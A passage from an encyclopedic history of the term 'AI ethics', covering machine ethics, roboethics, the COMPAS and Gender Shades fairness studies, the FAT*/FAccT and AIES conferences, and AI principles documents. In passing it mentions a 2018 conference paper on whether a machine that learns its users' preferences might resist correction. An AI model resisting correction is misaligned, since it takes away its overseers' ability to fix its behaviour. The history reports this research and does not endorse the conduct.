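# "AI ethics": the history of a label, from machine ethics to its contrast with "AI safety"

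## What "AI ethics" means, and its beginnings in machine ethics and roboethics (to 2013)

AI ethics is now the usual name for research on how artificial intelligence systems harm people and who is responsible for those harms. Its typical subjects are biased decisions about loans or jobs, surveillance, poor working conditions in the AI industry, and companies or officials who cannot explain their software's decisions. An AI ethicist is someone whose job or public role is to study such harms or advise on them. The name is older than this meaning. Few titles before 2016 combined the words "AI" and "ethics", and those that did could refer to almost any moral question: how engineers ought to behave, whether a machine could act rightly, whether people could wrong a machine, or what would become of humanity if machines grew far more intelligent than their makers.

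The phrase "ethical AI" still has two senses. In the older sense, it means a machine that itself acts ethically. In the later sense, which is now more common, it means AI that people build and use without unjust harm. A system can be ethical in one sense but not the other. A loan-scoring program can be ethical in the later sense without reasoning about ethics, and a robot that reasoned well about duty would still be unethical in that sense if its owner used it to spy on tenants.

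Winfield, Michael and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Ethics*, divide the field into two branches. The much larger one, in their account, concerns how the people who develop, make and operate robots and AIs should behave to reduce the harm from bad design, wrong application or misuse. They say it is usually called AI ethics or robot ethics. The smaller branch concerns how robots and AIs can themselves behave ethically, and they call it ethical AI, ethical robots or, most generally, machine ethics. So specialists were still using "ethical AI" in its older sense in 2019. In a small but typical slip, they also call machine ethics a "branch of AI ethics" just after giving that name to the other branch, so the label refers to both the whole field and its larger branch.

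The related term "AI safety" refers to research on preventing AI systems from causing accidents or catastrophe, including loss of human control. Part of that work concerns existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Commentators later treated AI ethics and AI safety as rival camps, but there is little evidence of that division in the literature up to 2013.

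### From computer ethics to machine ethics

The study of how people should use computers was already called computer ethics. In *What Is Computer Ethics?* (1985), the philosopher James Moor described it as dealing with policy vacuums, which arise when computers let people do new things and nobody has settled what they should do. Moor thought that one usually couldn't fill these vacuums by applying an ethical theory mechanically, because there is often a conceptual vacuum as well. Before making a rule about copying software, for instance, people must decide whether a program is, say, a text, a device or an idea. The policies, both personal and social, are all for human beings, and the computer is something they use.

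In the same decade, a few writers began to ask ethical questions about the machine itself. LaChat (1986), in *Artificial Intelligence and Ethics*, complained that philosophers and theologians had almost ignored AI, and that technical writers on ethics considered its effects on society but never the AI as the subject of an experiment. LaChat, who taught at a Methodist theological school in Ohio, asked whether it was ethical to build a machine with a personality at all. Modern medicine protects the human subjects of its experiments, and giving a machine the capacity for pain would seem to involve causing it some pain. He also asked whether an artificial intelligence could be moral. He expected most ethicists to find such questions "trivial, farfetched, or meaningless" beside the planet's present problems, a complaint that became much more prominent thirty years later.

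The term "machine ethics" followed within a year, in the same magazine. "A Question of Responsibility" (*AI Magazine*, Vol. 8 No. 1, spring 1987) was by the science writer M. Mitchell Waldrop, who is usually credited with the phrase. Waldrop wrote that intelligent machines will embody values and purposes "whether their programmers consciously intend them to or not". The article said people should therefore think explicitly about what those values are, and perhaps needed "a theory and practice of machine ethics" in the spirit of Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics. (A robot may not injure a human being; it must obey orders unless they conflict with the first law; and it must protect itself unless doing so conflicts with the first two.) Waldrop saw a hint of how this might work in programs that use a hierarchy of goals to guide their reasoning. Some of those goals could be ethical,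 though the hard part would be defining the ethical concepts precisely.

Waldrop's premise, that software carries values nobody chose, is close to the starting point of later research on biased algorithms. But Waldrop's followers took up the remedy, which was to put better values into the machine. In *Towards the Ethical Robot*, Gips (1991) also began from Asimov, and asked what the top-level instructions of a free-ranging mobile robot should look like. By 2005 there was enough interest in machine ethics for the main American association for AI research to hold a symposium on it.

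Moor, by then writing on machines as well as on their users, gave the new field its standard vocabulary in 2006 by distinguishing four kinds of ethical agent:

- An *ethical impact agent* is any machine whose effects one can judge ethically. Winfield and colleagues put nearly every real AI system here, from a shop's recommendations to programs that advise on loans, welfare payments or prison sentences.
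- An *implicit ethical agent* is a machine whose designers have built it to avoid unethical outcomes. It has no ethical principles inside it, only something like a fail-safe.
- An *explicit ethical agent* represents ethical principles and works out from them what to do.
- A *full ethical agent* makes moral judgments and can justify them, and also has consciousness, intentions and free will.

Some of these agents would be much harder to build than others. Adding a fail-safe is ordinary engineering, whereas a full ethical agent would probably need near-human intelligence. Moor considered even a sophisticated explicit ethical agent futuristic. *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, his later article for the magazine *Philosophy Now*, illustrates the idea with Robby, the robot in the 1956 film *Forbidden Planet*, who must obey commands but cannot kill a human being even when ordered to. Most of what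 people now call AI ethics is about ethical impact agents, the category that least interested people who hoped to build a moral machine.

### Computing the right action

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, hoped to build what Moor called an explicit ethical agent. In 2007, they distinguished machine ethics from computer ethics, which had traditionally dealt with how humans use machines. Machine ethics would deal with how machines behave toward their users and perhaps toward other machines. They argued that a machine that reaches the right answers without a principle to appeal to cannot justify those answers and has nothing to guide it in situations its programmers did not foresee.

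This requires that ethics be something a computer can calculate, and for a first candidate they took act utilitarianism, the theory that the right action is whichever is likely to bring the greatest net good, with everyone affected counting equally. The version they used measures good in pleasure and displeasure. For each person whom an action affects, the program needs an intensity (on a scale from −2 to 2, say), a duration (in days, say) and the probability that the feeling will occur. Then:

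Total net pleasure = Σ (intensity × duration × probability), summed over everyone affected

The program works out this total for every available action and picks the one with the highest total. In an invented example, a care home has one companion robot, and two residents, Ann and Ben, both want it for the next four days.

| Action | Ann | Ben | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann keeps the robot | 2 × 4 × 0.9 = 7.2 | −1 × 4 × 0.8 = −3.2 | 4.0 |
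| Ann and Ben share it | 1 × 4 × 0.4 = 1.6 | 1 × 4 × 0.4 = 1.6 | 3.2 |

Ann keeps the robot because 4.0 is more than 3.2. The Andersons thought a machine might well follow this theory better than people do. People tend to estimate instead of doing the sum, favour themselves and their friends, and overlook some options.

However, they did not think the theory was good enough. Its critics had pointed out that it can violate one person's rights for the sake of a greater total, and that it conflicts with justice, because what people deserve depends on the past and the sum includes only future effects. Ben's case shows both problems. The table subtracts his four bad days, but Ann's pleasure outweighs them. And if the staff had promised him the robot for this week, the calculation would not include the promise, except perhaps as a little extra disappointment.

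The Andersons preferred a theory with several *prima facie* duties, an idea they took from the philosopher W. D. Ross. A prima facie duty is an obligation that one should try to meet but that a stronger obligation can override in a particular case. Some of these duties concern consequences, such as doing good and avoiding harm, and others concern justice and rights. The staff would then have a duty to benefit Ann, a duty not to harm Ben and a duty to keep their word to him. This is closer to how people argue about such cases, but the formula always produces an answer, while a list of duties doesn't settle what to do when they conflict. The Andersons therefore had a program derive a principle for resolving conflicts from examples of correct ethical judgments, and they had made this work in one limited domain.

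They advised starting with medicine, because medical ethicists had discussed many real cases and because the goal, the best possible health of the patient, is one that people can defend. They observed that in business and law the goal may be to make as much money as possible or to serve a guilty client, and ethics only limits how that goal is pursued. The advice was sensible for a young field, but it also steered machine ethics away from the commercial and legal settings that much of the later research on biased algorithms examined.

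The results remained modest. Winfield and colleagues describe a test of a later system by the Andersons, in which a panel of five ethicists agreed with 75 to 100 per cent of the system's decisions, depending on the domain. The most contested question, which the ethicists also found hard, was whether a care worker or robot should accept a patient's refusal of treatment as final or try to change the patient's mind. The panel was small, and critics of such tests object that agreement with a machine's decisions is not evidence about the reasoning behind them. As of 2019, Winfield and colleagues knew of only five experimental demonstrations of ethical robots, all in tightly controlled laboratory settings.

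### Roboethics and the people behind the robot

While the Andersons were working on principles for machines, a group of European roboticists took up the ethics of their own profession. The Italian roboticist Gianmarco Veruggio coined the word "roboethics" in 2002, evidently modelling it on "bioethics". According to *Roboethics* (Veruggio, 2010), the word was first used officially at the First International Symposium on Roboethics, in Sanremo in 2004. That year the robotics society of the IEEE, an engineers' association, set up a technical committee on the subject. EURON, the European Robotics Research Network, then paid for a working meeting in Genoa in early 2006, which led to a 42-page survey of the problems, the *EURON Roboethics Roadmap* (Veruggio, 2006). More than fifty scientists and technologists contributed to the survey.

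The contributors knew about machine ethics but chose not to pursue it, at least for the time being. They focused on "not the robot and its artificial ethics, but the human ethics" of those who design, manufacture and use robots. One reason was that the document looked only a decade ahead. Questions about robot consciousness, free will or dignity seemed premature for that period, while military robots, terrorism and implants in the human body were already urgent. The contributors also held that an artificial ethics in a robot's control system would have no foundation unless roboethics had first become established in society.

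On industrial robots, the roadmap accordingly focused on lost jobs and recommended welfare policies and retraining. For humanoid robots, it called for a recorder like an aircraft's black box, serial numbers like those of cars, and encryption of the personal data that a robot collects. It also borrowed a checklist of privacy, accuracy, intellectual property and access from computer and information ethics. A reader of AI policy papers from the 2020s would recognise nearly all of this. But even the roadmap did not firmly separate the ethics of robots from the ethics of the people who make them. One of its open questions was "Is Roboethics the ethics of robots or the ethics of robotic scientists?", and its catalogue of views about what robots are included the idea that they will become a new species, morally better than their makers.

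The roadmap sorts roboticists by their attitude to ethics into those with "short-term" concerns and those with "long-term" ones. The short-term group wants to help people in accordance with existing values and conventions, for example by assisting the elderly. The long-term group is concerned with global questions such as the digital divide, the gap in access to technology between rich and poor countries or between young and old. They wonder whether industrialised countries should develop robotics differently, to make it more useful to poor ones. "Long-term" is easy to misread now, because in later arguments about AI it usually suggests superintelligence and the survival of humanity. In the usage of the 2020s, the roadmap's long-term concerns would belong to AI ethics.

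### One label for mortgages and extinction

The label "AI ethics" did not yet exclude people concerned with AI safety. The best evidence is *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, by Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom later accounts place firmly on the safety side. Bostrom was a philosopher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Yudkowsky worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, which studied how to make superhuman AI safe. *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* opens with the example of a bank that uses a machine learning program to recommend mortgage applications for approval. A rejected applicant sues for racial discrimination, and the bank answers that discrimination is impossible because the program never sees an applicant's race. Yet the approval rate for black applicants keeps falling, and when testers submit ten applications that human judges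 consider equally good, the program accepts the white applicants and rejects the black applicants.

If the program is a complicated neural network, Bostrom and Yudkowsky explain, it may be nearly impossible to find out why. With a more transparent method, such as a decision tree, an auditor might discover that the program relies on the addresses of people who were born or used to live in very poor areas. From this example they list what society should require of such software, including transparency, predictability, resistance to manipulation and a person who can take the blame. The chapter was in circulation by 2011, but the printed handbook did not appear until June 2014. Bostrom and Yudkowsky also remark in passing that the algorithms already used in society were "usually not labeled 'AI'", which may help explain why people who studied the harms of those algorithms did not at first call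 their subject AI ethics.

The later parts of the chapter cover general intelligence, the moral status of machines and superintelligence. The phrase "the discipline of AI ethics" appears in the part on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that is competent across many domains, as people are. Bostrom and Yudkowsky argue that this discipline would differ from the ethics of other technologies because engineers could not predict the system's particular actions and would have to verify what it was trying to do. People now call that problem AI safety or alignment. On moral status, they hold that it should make no difference whether a mind runs on silicon or neurons if its function and experience are the same. In the part on superintelligence, they place an unjustly refused mortgage and the extinction of humanity on the same scale, the first as an individual stake and the second as a global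 one. They plainly thought the second far larger, but they still treated the first as a proper part of the subject and gave it the opening pages.

Other writers used the neighbouring labels just as freely. Ruffo's *The robot, a stranger to ethics* (2012) appeared in the volume for a 2012 congress, *The Machine Question: AI, Ethics and Moral Responsibility*, whose title question concerned the moral standing of machines themselves. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) looked for "a machine ethics suitable for navigating an intelligence explosion", a runaway process in which an AI keeps improving its own intelligence. They treated the control of superintelligence as a problem within machine ethics.

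Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, wanted a different name and method. Yampolskiy's *Artificial intelligence safety engineering*, subtitled "Why machine ethics is a wrong approach", criticises attempts to let machines make ethical decisions and attempts to give them rights. Yampolskiy proposed a science of safety engineering instead, with a challenge to build systems that can prove they are safe even while they repeatedly improve themselves. In *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yampolskiy and Fox extended the criticism to schemes that would merely constrain an AI's behaviour, and described the alternative as engineering based on "maximizing for what humans value". Elsewhere Yampolskiy asked only that safety work supplement the philosophical discussion.

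It is unclear how much of machine ethics this would remove, because a system that maximizes for what humans value needs some account of what they value, and the Andersons were trying to supply one. Conversely, Winfield and colleagues report a frequent objection that so-called ethical robots are only "safety plus" machines. They answer that when a passer-by stops a distracted child from walking into a hole, the act keeps the child safe but is also moral because of the intention behind it. They concede that a robot has no intentions, but argue that its designers do. This answer justifies the word "ethical" by attributing the ethics to the designers, which is roughly where Yampolskiy wanted it.

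Yampolskiy's objection concerns machines as moral agents and as holders of rights, so it does not apply to the branch about human conduct, which covers cases such as a bank that cannot explain why it refused a mortgage. Veruggio's contributors had set artificial ethics aside years earlier and still found many other issues to write about. Safety engineering is something required of the people who build AI, so under Winfield and colleagues' division it would fall largely within the branch they call AI ethics.

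## Research on biased algorithms and the founding of FAccT (2014 to 2022)

When large numbers of researchers began to study cases like Bostrom and Yudkowsky's mortgage program, few called the work AI ethics. Most of this harms research, meaning research on damage that AI systems already do, went under the name "fairness, accountability and transparency". The phrase came from Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning (FAT/ML), a one-day workshop in Montreal on 12 December 2014 that Moritz Hardt and Solon Barocas organised as part of NIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Their announcement, NIPS's *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*, mentioned "growing anxieties" about the use of machine learning in decisions on jobs, healthcare, education and policing. It also cited a review of big data, ordered by President Obama that year, which warned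 of harms to society beyond the loss of privacy.

The subject felt new to at least some attendees. Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician, wrote on her blog, mathbabe, that when she left a job in industry in 2011 to study such questions, nobody else had been thinking about them as far as she knew (*Fairness, accountability, and transparency in big data models*, 2014). *Taking Stock at FAccT* (Dudy, Simson and Long, 2026) lists further FAT/ML workshops at machine learning and data mining conferences in 2015, 2017 and 2018.

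### COMPAS and the choice between fairness measures

The field's best-known case came from journalists at the American newsroom ProPublica, who in 2016 examined COMPAS, a commercial score that courts use to predict whether a defendant will offend again. According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the reporters obtained the scores of all 18,610 people assessed with COMPAS in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. They kept the 11,757 who were assessed before trial and matched them to public criminal records by name and date of birth.

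COMPAS rates each defendant from 1 to 10. ProPublica treated a score of 5 or more, which the maker labels medium or high, as a prediction that the person would reoffend. A new arrest within two years counted as reoffending, though traffic tickets and some minor violations did not. The reporters had two years of records for 7,214 people, and their counts for black and white defendants give these rates:

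| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Reoffended within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Rated higher risk, among those who did not reoffend | 45% | 23% |
| Rated low risk, among those who did reoffend | 28% | 48% |
| Reoffended, among those rated higher risk | 63% | 59% |

Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as their white counterparts to have a higher-risk COMPAS score, while white defendants who did reoffend were more likely than their black counterparts to have a lower-risk score. In a statistical model ProPublica used to control for prior crimes, later reoffending, age and sex, black defendants were still 45 per cent more likely to get a higher score.

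Northpointe, which made COMPAS, replied that ProPublica had chosen the wrong test. It defended the score by predictive parity, the standard that a higher-risk rating should be right equally often for each race. COMPAS did fairly well by that standard, as the last row of the table shows. ProPublica answered that this standard reflected the perspective of the judges who use the score, and that the score looks very different to defendants, particularly those it wrongly classifies as future criminals.

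Both sides had their numbers right. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova explained the stalemate with an identity, an equation that holds for any yes-or-no prediction about any group:

FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × (1−FNR)

- *FPR*, the false positive rate, is the share of people who do not reoffend whom the tool nevertheless rates as higher risk.
- *p*, the base rate, is the share of the whole group who reoffend.
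- *PPV*, the positive predictive value, is the share of those rated higher risk who do reoffend. Predictive parity means that the PPV is the same for each group.
- *FNR*, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the tool rates as low risk.

Suppose a tool has a positive predictive value (PPV) of 0.6 and a false negative rate of 0.35 for each of two groups of 1,000 people. In the first group the base rate is 0.5, so 500 people reoffend and the tool flags 65 per cent of them, or 325. A PPV of 0.6 means two wrong flags for every three right ones, so the tool also flags about 217 of the 500 people who do not reoffend, a false positive rate of about 43 per cent. In the second group the base rate is 0.3. The tool flags 195 of the 300 reoffenders and, in the same proportion, 130 of the other 700 people, for a false positive rate of about 19 per cent.

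A more accurate tool would lower both false positive rates. But if the PPV and FNR are equal across the groups, the first group's rate will still be two and a third times the second's, because the ratio depends only on the base rates. The exceptions are a tool that never flags anyone wrongly and one that flags nobody correctly. Engineers could set a higher threshold for the first group to lower its false positive rate, but then the PPV or the FNR would differ between the groups, and somebody could reasonably call that unfair too. In Broward County, the black false positive rate would be about 1.6 times the white one if the PPV and FNR were equal. The actual ratio was 1.9, so the base rates alone do not account for the whole gap.

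Better engineering therefore could not settle the dispute. It takes a value judgement to decide whether it matters more that a score means the same thing for everyone or that innocent people face the same risk of a wrong label. Sebastian Benthall, a researcher who attended the field's first full conference, counted twenty-one definitions of fairness. He concluded in _Critical reflections on FAT* 2018_ that what fairness is had turned out to be an "inherently political question".

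Some of the dispute was still about facts. ProPublica used arrests to measure reoffending, so if the police arrest black people more readily for the same conduct, its base rates are wrong. The data also contained a mistake, which *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) traced to the two-year cutoff. ProPublica had applied the cutoff to people who did not reoffend but not properly to those who did. Correcting the mistake lowers the overall rate of reoffending from 45.1 to 36.2 per cent and changes the predictive values, but makes little difference to the false positive and false negative rates on which ProPublica based its original charge.

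### Two conferences in one month

By 2018 the workshops had outgrown the conferences that hosted them. On 23 and 24 February that year, the organisers held the first Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency at New York University's law school. They called it FAT*, with the asterisk as a wildcard, because it brought together FAT/ML and similar workshops on recommender systems, language processing and data. In a press release still on the ACM FAccT website, they announced 17 peer-reviewed papers and said they expected over 450 people. In *CFP*, the call for papers for the following year, Ekstrand reported that the meeting had sold out and accepted a quarter of submissions.

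The press release describes the subject as "algorithmic systems". It does not contain the phrase "AI ethics", and "AI" appears only in the names of two funders. This fits Bostrom and Yudkowsky's earlier remark that people did not usually call such algorithms AI.

A conference with "ethics" in its title had opened three weeks earlier in New Orleans. The AAAI, the main American association for AI research, and the ACM, the largest association of computer scientists, founded the Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES) in response to concerns about "value alignment, data handling and bias, regulations, and workforce displacement". Value alignment means getting an AI system to act on human values. The call for papers, *AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society*, covered fairness, law and jobs, as well as "Human-level AI" and "Controlling AI". More than 300 people registered, according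 to the retrospective *1st AAAI/ACM Conference on Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Society* (2018).

AIES's *Program Guide* (2018) shows that the label still covered a wide range of subjects. The meeting began with a public panel on "the advent and consequences of superhuman intelligence". The first session the next morning, on value alignment, included a paper on whether a machine that learns its users' preferences might resist correction. A session on bias and fairness began an hour later, with papers including one on unintended bias in text classification, and a session on machine ethics took place the following day. The sponsors included IBM, DeepMind's ethics unit and two organisations concerned with existential risk, the Future of Life Institute and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. In February 2018, "AI ethics" had much the same range as in Bostrom and Yudkowsky's chapter,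 while the researchers who concentrated on present harms met under another name.

FAT* affiliated with the ACM in 2019 and changed its name to FAccT in early 2020. FAccT's by-laws (2023) date the new name to 25 January, just before that year's meeting in Barcelona, but the conference's website puts the change immediately after the meeting. In *The 2020 ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency*, Veale reminded prospective authors that the organisers had announced the change a year ahead. None of these sources gives a reason for it. The organisers may have wanted to avoid an abbreviation that spells "fat", but this is a guess.

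### Gender Shades

The most famous paper from the first FAT* was *Gender Shades*, by Joy Buolamwini of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft. Gebru's departure from Google in 2020 made her a central figure in disputes over AI ethics. She and Buolamwini tested three commercial programs that classify faces in photographs as male or female. Existing collections of test photographs contained mostly light-skinned faces, so they assembled a new one with 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They sorted the faces into lighter and darker using dermatologists' six-point scale for skin type.

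Overall, the programs were right about 88 to 94 per cent of the faces. The errors were very unevenly distributed:

| Error rate | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

In a follow-up audit in 2019, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini found that all three companies had cut their error rates for darker-skinned women by about 18 to 30 percentage points. Amazon's program, which the first study had not tested, misclassified 31 per cent of these women.

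Unlike the COMPAS dispute, this looked like a problem engineers could solve, since no group has to do worse for another to do better. But Benthall reported that while the speakers were proud of the improvements some companies had made in response, part of the audience found it hard to celebrate a more effective technology for automated surveillance. A program that is equally accurate for every group may still do people no good if the police use it to follow them. Error rates don't show whether a program benefits the people it is used on, and that question led the field beyond measuring bias.

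### Labour, surveillance and accountability

Benthall also complained that few speakers at the first FAT* criticised the large technology companies directly, and that many offered technical fixes for social and economic problems. He suggested adding a J to the name, for justice. The organisers were already moving in that direction. In 2019 a member of the programme committee announced a new social sciences and humanities track to internet researchers in AoIR's _Look out for the FAT*2020 CfP_. The message presented the track as a response to critical scholars who thought that unfair systems needed more than a "computational tweak".

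A leading work on labour was *Ghost Work* (2019), by the anthropologist Mary L. Gray and the computer scientist Siddharth Suri. It describes the people in the United States and India who label data and check content for online platforms, often for low pay and without the protections of ordinary employment. This harm comes from how companies produce AI, so a system could pass every fairness test and still depend on badly paid, unprotected work.

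In *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019), Shoshana Zuboff argued that companies record people's behaviour to predict and influence it, and sell those predictions to others. Surveillance also came up at the 2020 ACM FAT meeting. Shin (2020), in *Critiquing and rethinking at ACM FAT 2020*, describes a study of an Oregon police department that had outsourced the monitoring of people's social media, with racial bias in who was monitored.

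*Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, which Raji and colleagues presented at the same meeting, was the leading work on accountability. It drew on how aerospace, medical device and finance companies audit themselves, and set out a procedure that an AI developer could follow from the start of a project to its release. This made "accountability" more definite. Shin reports another speaker's objection that the word is vague until one specifies who must answer, to whom, for what and with what consequences. An internal audit specifies some of this, but the company still answers mainly to itself.

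ACM FAT*'s *Program Schedule* (2020) also contains an early use of the new label, in a session called "Bridging the Gap from AI Ethics Research to Practice". A press release two years earlier had avoided the phrase "AI ethics", but by 2020 people at the conference could use it for their own field without explaining it.

### What the conferences published

By then some of the field's members had begun to study it. Laufer, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Four Years of FAccT*, classified the 224 papers and abstracts in the conference's proceedings from 2018 to 2021. They found that 69 per cent dealt with fairness, 26 per cent with transparency, 26 per cent with accountability and 17 per cent with long-term impact, with some papers counted under several headings. Most of the fairness papers were about unequal outcomes between social groups, and few were about fair procedures. Papers on accountability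 mainly proposed technical audits or industry standards, with little on regulation or how to enforce it. The most common subject under "long-term impact" was trust and disinformation, so "long-term" did not imply superintelligence here, just as it had not for the European roboticists of 2006.

Laufer and colleagues also sent a questionnaire to 918 authors, reviewers and organisers. Only 60 answered, so the replies are more useful as a list of complaints than as a measure of opinion. Respondents objected to the influence of industry and to the assumption of American values. Some thought the conference was too technical, while others had met open disdain for engineers. One complained that the field used even "AI" and "algorithm" incoherently. Of the 54 who described their politics, two thirds chose "liberal" and none chose "conservative" or "libertarian". When asked what other values the conference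 should address, respondents proposed safety, among many others, so at least some evidently did not see it as belonging to a rival field.

Birhane, Ruane and colleagues (2022), in *The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics*, covered FAccT and AIES together and described both as "exclusively dedicated to AI Ethics". They use AI ethics as the umbrella term for work on fairness, accountability, transparency, explainability, bias, equity and justice. They mention superintelligence only as an example of the hypothetical questions that traditional philosophy can lead to, at the expense of people AI already harms. Their usage is close to the label's present meaning and narrower than the one AIES had started with four years earlier.

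They analysed 526 papers from 2018 to 2021. They called a paper "concrete" if it dealt with an existing application or with particular people, and "agnostic" if it mentioned no impact on individuals or groups.

| Share of papers | 2018 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Concrete, both conferences | 41% | 59% |
| Agnostic, both conferences | 61% | 29% |
| Agnostic, AIES | 70% | 34% |
| Agnostic, FAccT | 12% | 22% |

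The two conferences differed widely at first but were becoming more alike, mostly because AIES changed. (The 12 per cent for FAccT in 2018 represents only two papers.) Even so, over the four years 71 per cent of all papers either ignored such impacts or mentioned unequal harm only in passing, and Birhane and colleagues judged the field's attention to marginalised groups shallow. Their main example was COMPAS. Many authors cited ProPublica's study or used its data to make predictions of reoffending fairer, but few asked how policing had shaped the data or whether better predictions would help the people subject to them.

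The trend is fairly clear, but how to judge it depends on what one wants from the field. Two people coded nearly every paper and agreed closely, so they applied the categories consistently, but the categories themselves may not be the right ones. A purely mathematical treatment of fairness counts as abstract by definition, even though a result like Chouldechova's identity matters to every court that uses a risk score. Birhane and colleagues also had a category for "inadequate" papers, which included a project to predict re-arrests in Los Angeles so that social services could help those at risk. They objected that the researchers had thought too little about racism in the justice system, which may well be right but is a criticism of the project rather than a measurement.

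Later studies have examined whom the research leaves out. *WEIRD FAccTs* (2023) found that 84 per cent of 128 FAccT papers from 2018 to 2022 drew only on Western participants. In the summer of 2025, Dudy and colleagues invited people on the conference's online channels to vote on 59 statements about it, most of which the participants had written. The 128 people who took part broadly accepted that FAccT leans towards the United States and the West, but they were less sure what to do about it, and they disagreed about how much corporate money the conference should take. They were volunteers and may not represent the wider membership. Dudy and colleagues call the field "AI ethics/responsible AI", so "AI ethics" is still not its only name.

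## Principles documents, ethics boards and the job of AI ethicist (2016 to 2026)

While researchers on biased algorithms were meeting as FAT*, companies and governments were making the words "AI ethics" common. Borenstein, Grodzinsky and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics*, searched Google Scholar for articles and books whose titles combined "ethics" or "ethical" with "AI" or "artificial intelligence". Their counts rose steeply after 2015:

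| Year | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titles | 12 | 10 | 21 | 45 | 128 | 334 |

For the whole period from 1985 to 2015 they found only 81 such titles, about a quarter of the number for 2019 alone.

Counting titles does not separate the different senses of the words, so an article on "ethical AI" counts the same whether it is about moral machines or fair lending. The search would also find Bostrom and Yudkowsky's chapter, which discusses superintelligence, but miss *Gender Shades*. Some of the rise must also reflect the growth of writing about AI in general, which Borenstein and colleagues did not subtract. Their article shows how broad the label still was in January 2021. They chose three important issues in AI ethics: who gets a say in designing AI systems, who is responsible for experiments on the public such as Microsoft's chatbot Tay, and whether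 some AI artifacts should count as persons.

Technical AI researchers seem to have contributed little to the early part of the rise. Prates, Avelar and Lamb (2018), in *On Quantifying and Understanding the Role of Ethics in AI Research*, searched the titles of 110,108 papers from leading conferences and journals for ethics-related words. Even with broad terms such as "privacy", "security" and "law" included, the main AI and robotics conferences never averaged more than about 12 matches per thousand titles. The study is too early to show whether those conferences later caught up.

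### Asilomar, Google, Brussels and the OECD

Much of the new usage came with principles documents, which are published lists of values that a company, government or other body says AI should respect. Winfield and colleagues counted seven sets in 2017 alone, including the influential Asilomar principles, which the Future of Life Institute drew up at a conference in California that January. The 23 Asilomar principles are grouped under "Research Issues", "Ethics and Values" and "Longer-term Issues". The ethics group begins with safety and goes on to privacy, explanations for automated decisions in court, value alignment and an arms race in autonomous weapons. The longer-term group covers existential risk, AI that improves itself, and superintelligence, so the list addresses these as well as present harms.

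Google published its AI principles in June 2018, during a staff protest over Project Maven, a Pentagon project that used AI to analyse drone video. The company promised to avoid unfair bias and to be accountable to people, and said it would not develop weapons. Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology writing in Public Seminar in 2024, points out that these promises did not rule out work for armed forces, and that Google's chief executive would not say whether the weapons pledge covered Maven. In February 2025 Google removed its pledges on weapons and surveillance, which it was free to do because nobody else could enforce them.

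The European Commission asked a High-Level Expert Group of 52 people to write guidelines. According to the Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), the group received more than 500 comments on its first draft and presented the final text on 8 April 2019. The group defined trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust, and set seven requirements for it, including human oversight, technical safety, privacy, non-discrimination and accountability.

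People concerned with existential risk also contributed to the EU's ethics guidelines. *EU Ethics Guidelines published* (2019), a notice from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), reports that the centre's co-founder Jaan Tallinn sat on the expert group and that two CSER researchers gave advice. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2019) summarised the guidelines' "critical concerns", which included scoring citizens without their consent, artificial consciousness and self-improving artificial general intelligence.

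In May 2019, 42 countries adopted the AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Like the Commission's experts, the OECD used the phrase "trustworthy AI".

### Agreement on words

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) collected 84 ethics guidelines from around the world for their survey, *Artificial Intelligence*. They took 27 from existing lists on the web and 28 from Google searches for phrases such as "AI principles" and "ethical AI". They found another 17 by following references, and 12 by watching for new publications until 23 April 2019. One researcher tagged the relevant text, and two then sorted the tags into ethical principles.

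Companies had issued 19 of the documents and government agencies 18. The United States and the United Kingdom together accounted for 34, while no African or South American country had a document of its own. The search covered only five European languages, which may explain part of the imbalance. No principle appeared in all 84, but five appeared in more than half:

| Principle | Documents (of 84) |
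|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 |
| Justice and fairness | 68 |
| Non-maleficence (avoiding harm) | 60 |
| Responsibility | 60 |
| Privacy | 47 |
| Sustainability | 14 |
| Solidarity | 6 |

The agreement was much weaker than the table suggests. On transparency, some documents called on companies to disclose source code, others their use of data, their investments or the limits of their systems. Data protection offices and non-profit organisations mostly proposed audits, while companies mostly proposed technical solutions. On responsibility, Jobin and colleagues found that documents variously held developers, designers, institutions or the industry accountable for AI. One, from the business software company Sage, suggested holding the AI itself accountable much as one would a human, which most of the other organisations would have rejected.

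Some of the agreement also came from how the documents were counted. A document counted under non-maleficence if it mentioned safety, security, harm or prevention, so one about hacking and one about racial discrimination would both have counted as endorsing the same principle. A reader who accepted all five principles would still not know what to do when they conflict. For example, larger and more diverse datasets may reduce bias, but collecting them can leave people with less control over their personal data.

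### Whether principles change what developers do

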